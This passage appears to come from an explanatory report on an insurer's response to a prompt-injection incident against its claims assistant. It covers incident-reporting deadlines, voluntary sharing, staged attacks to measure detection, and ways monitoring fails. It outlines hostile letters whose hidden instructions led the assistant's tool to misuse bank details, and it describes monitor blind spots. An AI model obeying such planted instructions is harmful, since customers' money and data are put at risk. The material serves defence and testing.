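| US bank regulators' incident rule | Banks | 36 hours after deciding that an incident is serious enough to report | Since 2022 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
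| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

The insurer knew about the leak at 2:50 on Saturday, so it has until 2:50 on Tuesday to notify the data protection regulator. The first report can be incomplete. The insurer should also tell its financial regulators and warn the 31 customers, since a thief could use their bank details. If it has American customers, it needs a lawyer to check state law, because all 50 states have their own rules on reporting data breaches.

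The EU may change the 72-hour deadline. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simpler reporting rules. They want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report, but no obligation has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, so the August 2026 start date for incident reporting in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) is out of date. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, now gives December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guidelines still list the Commission's guidance on incident reports as a draft.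 According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system already on the market by December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later.

The insurer's two models probably won't count as high-risk even then. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not home or motor claims. The list also exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Even if this rule doesn't apply, the insurer would do well to keep an unaltered copy of the assistant.

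The American state laws in the table apply to companies that develop the largest models, not to their customers. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports, so an insurer that depends on such a model may never see them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

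Voluntary sharing may do more to help other insurers. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that MITRE launched in September 2024 for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. The reports use STIX 2.1, a standard format that security software can read. The insurer could share the hidden text, how the attacker used the tool and the check that caught it, without naming customers. It could also submit the incident to MITRE ATLAS as a case study.

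### Test the monitoring with staged attacks

The insurer can estimate what share of attacks its monitoring misses by staging attacks on itself. Real attacks can't show this, because the insurer doesn't know about the ones it missed. Over three months, a tester carries out 20 attacks of different kinds, including some at night and at weekends, using invented customers and false bank details. One manager knows the schedule and can stop an attack, but the people who handle alerts don't know about the tests.

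If they catch 14 of the 20, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Catching 56 of 80 would narrow the interval to between 59% and 79%.

The insurer should also record the step at which each missed attack got through. If the detectors raised alerts for 18 of the 20 attacks but staff opened only 14 of those alerts, getting staff to read every alert would catch four more attacks, while a new detector would catch at most two more.

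Speed matters too. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest reporting the mean time to detect and contain each kind of attack. But a missed attack has no detection time, so the mean can improve when monitoring gets worse. Suppose staff caught eight of 20 staged attacks within an hour, three later the same day and three after several days. If they had missed the last three, the mean detection time would have been much shorter. Reporting that they caught 40% of all staged attacks within an hour is more informative. To measure containment, the tester can ask whoever is on duty to disconnect a tool and time how long it takes.

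The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an incident. These can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to shut down the assistant, but they don't test whether an alert would reach anyone.

### Common failures

**Nobody reads the alerts.** The action check had also flagged the first hostile letter, 11 days before the Saturday alert, but the earlier alert went to a shared mailbox and nobody opened it. Each alert should go to a named person, then to a manager if that person doesn't respond by a set deadline. For alerts about bank details, the insurer could have a program disconnect the tool immediately. A false alarm would then only send some letters to a handler.

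**A monitor stops recording tool calls.** A software update might rename a field so that the log still receives entries but no longer includes tool calls. Alerts would then fall to zero, as they might in a week without attacks, and an alert for an empty log would not detect the problem. To detect it, the insurer can send the service a daily test letter with a harmless hidden instruction that should always raise an alert, and investigate on any day when it doesn't.

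**The findings never reach the validators.** The security team fixes the tool and closes the case, while the validator keeps testing the assistant on the same 400 ordinary letters. The next version could then pass validation with the same weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends records that link each finding to its fix and to the test of that fix. The insurer can enforce this by requiring the validator to sign before anyone closes a case. The validator signs after adding the hostile letters to the tests, and variations the developers have not seen.
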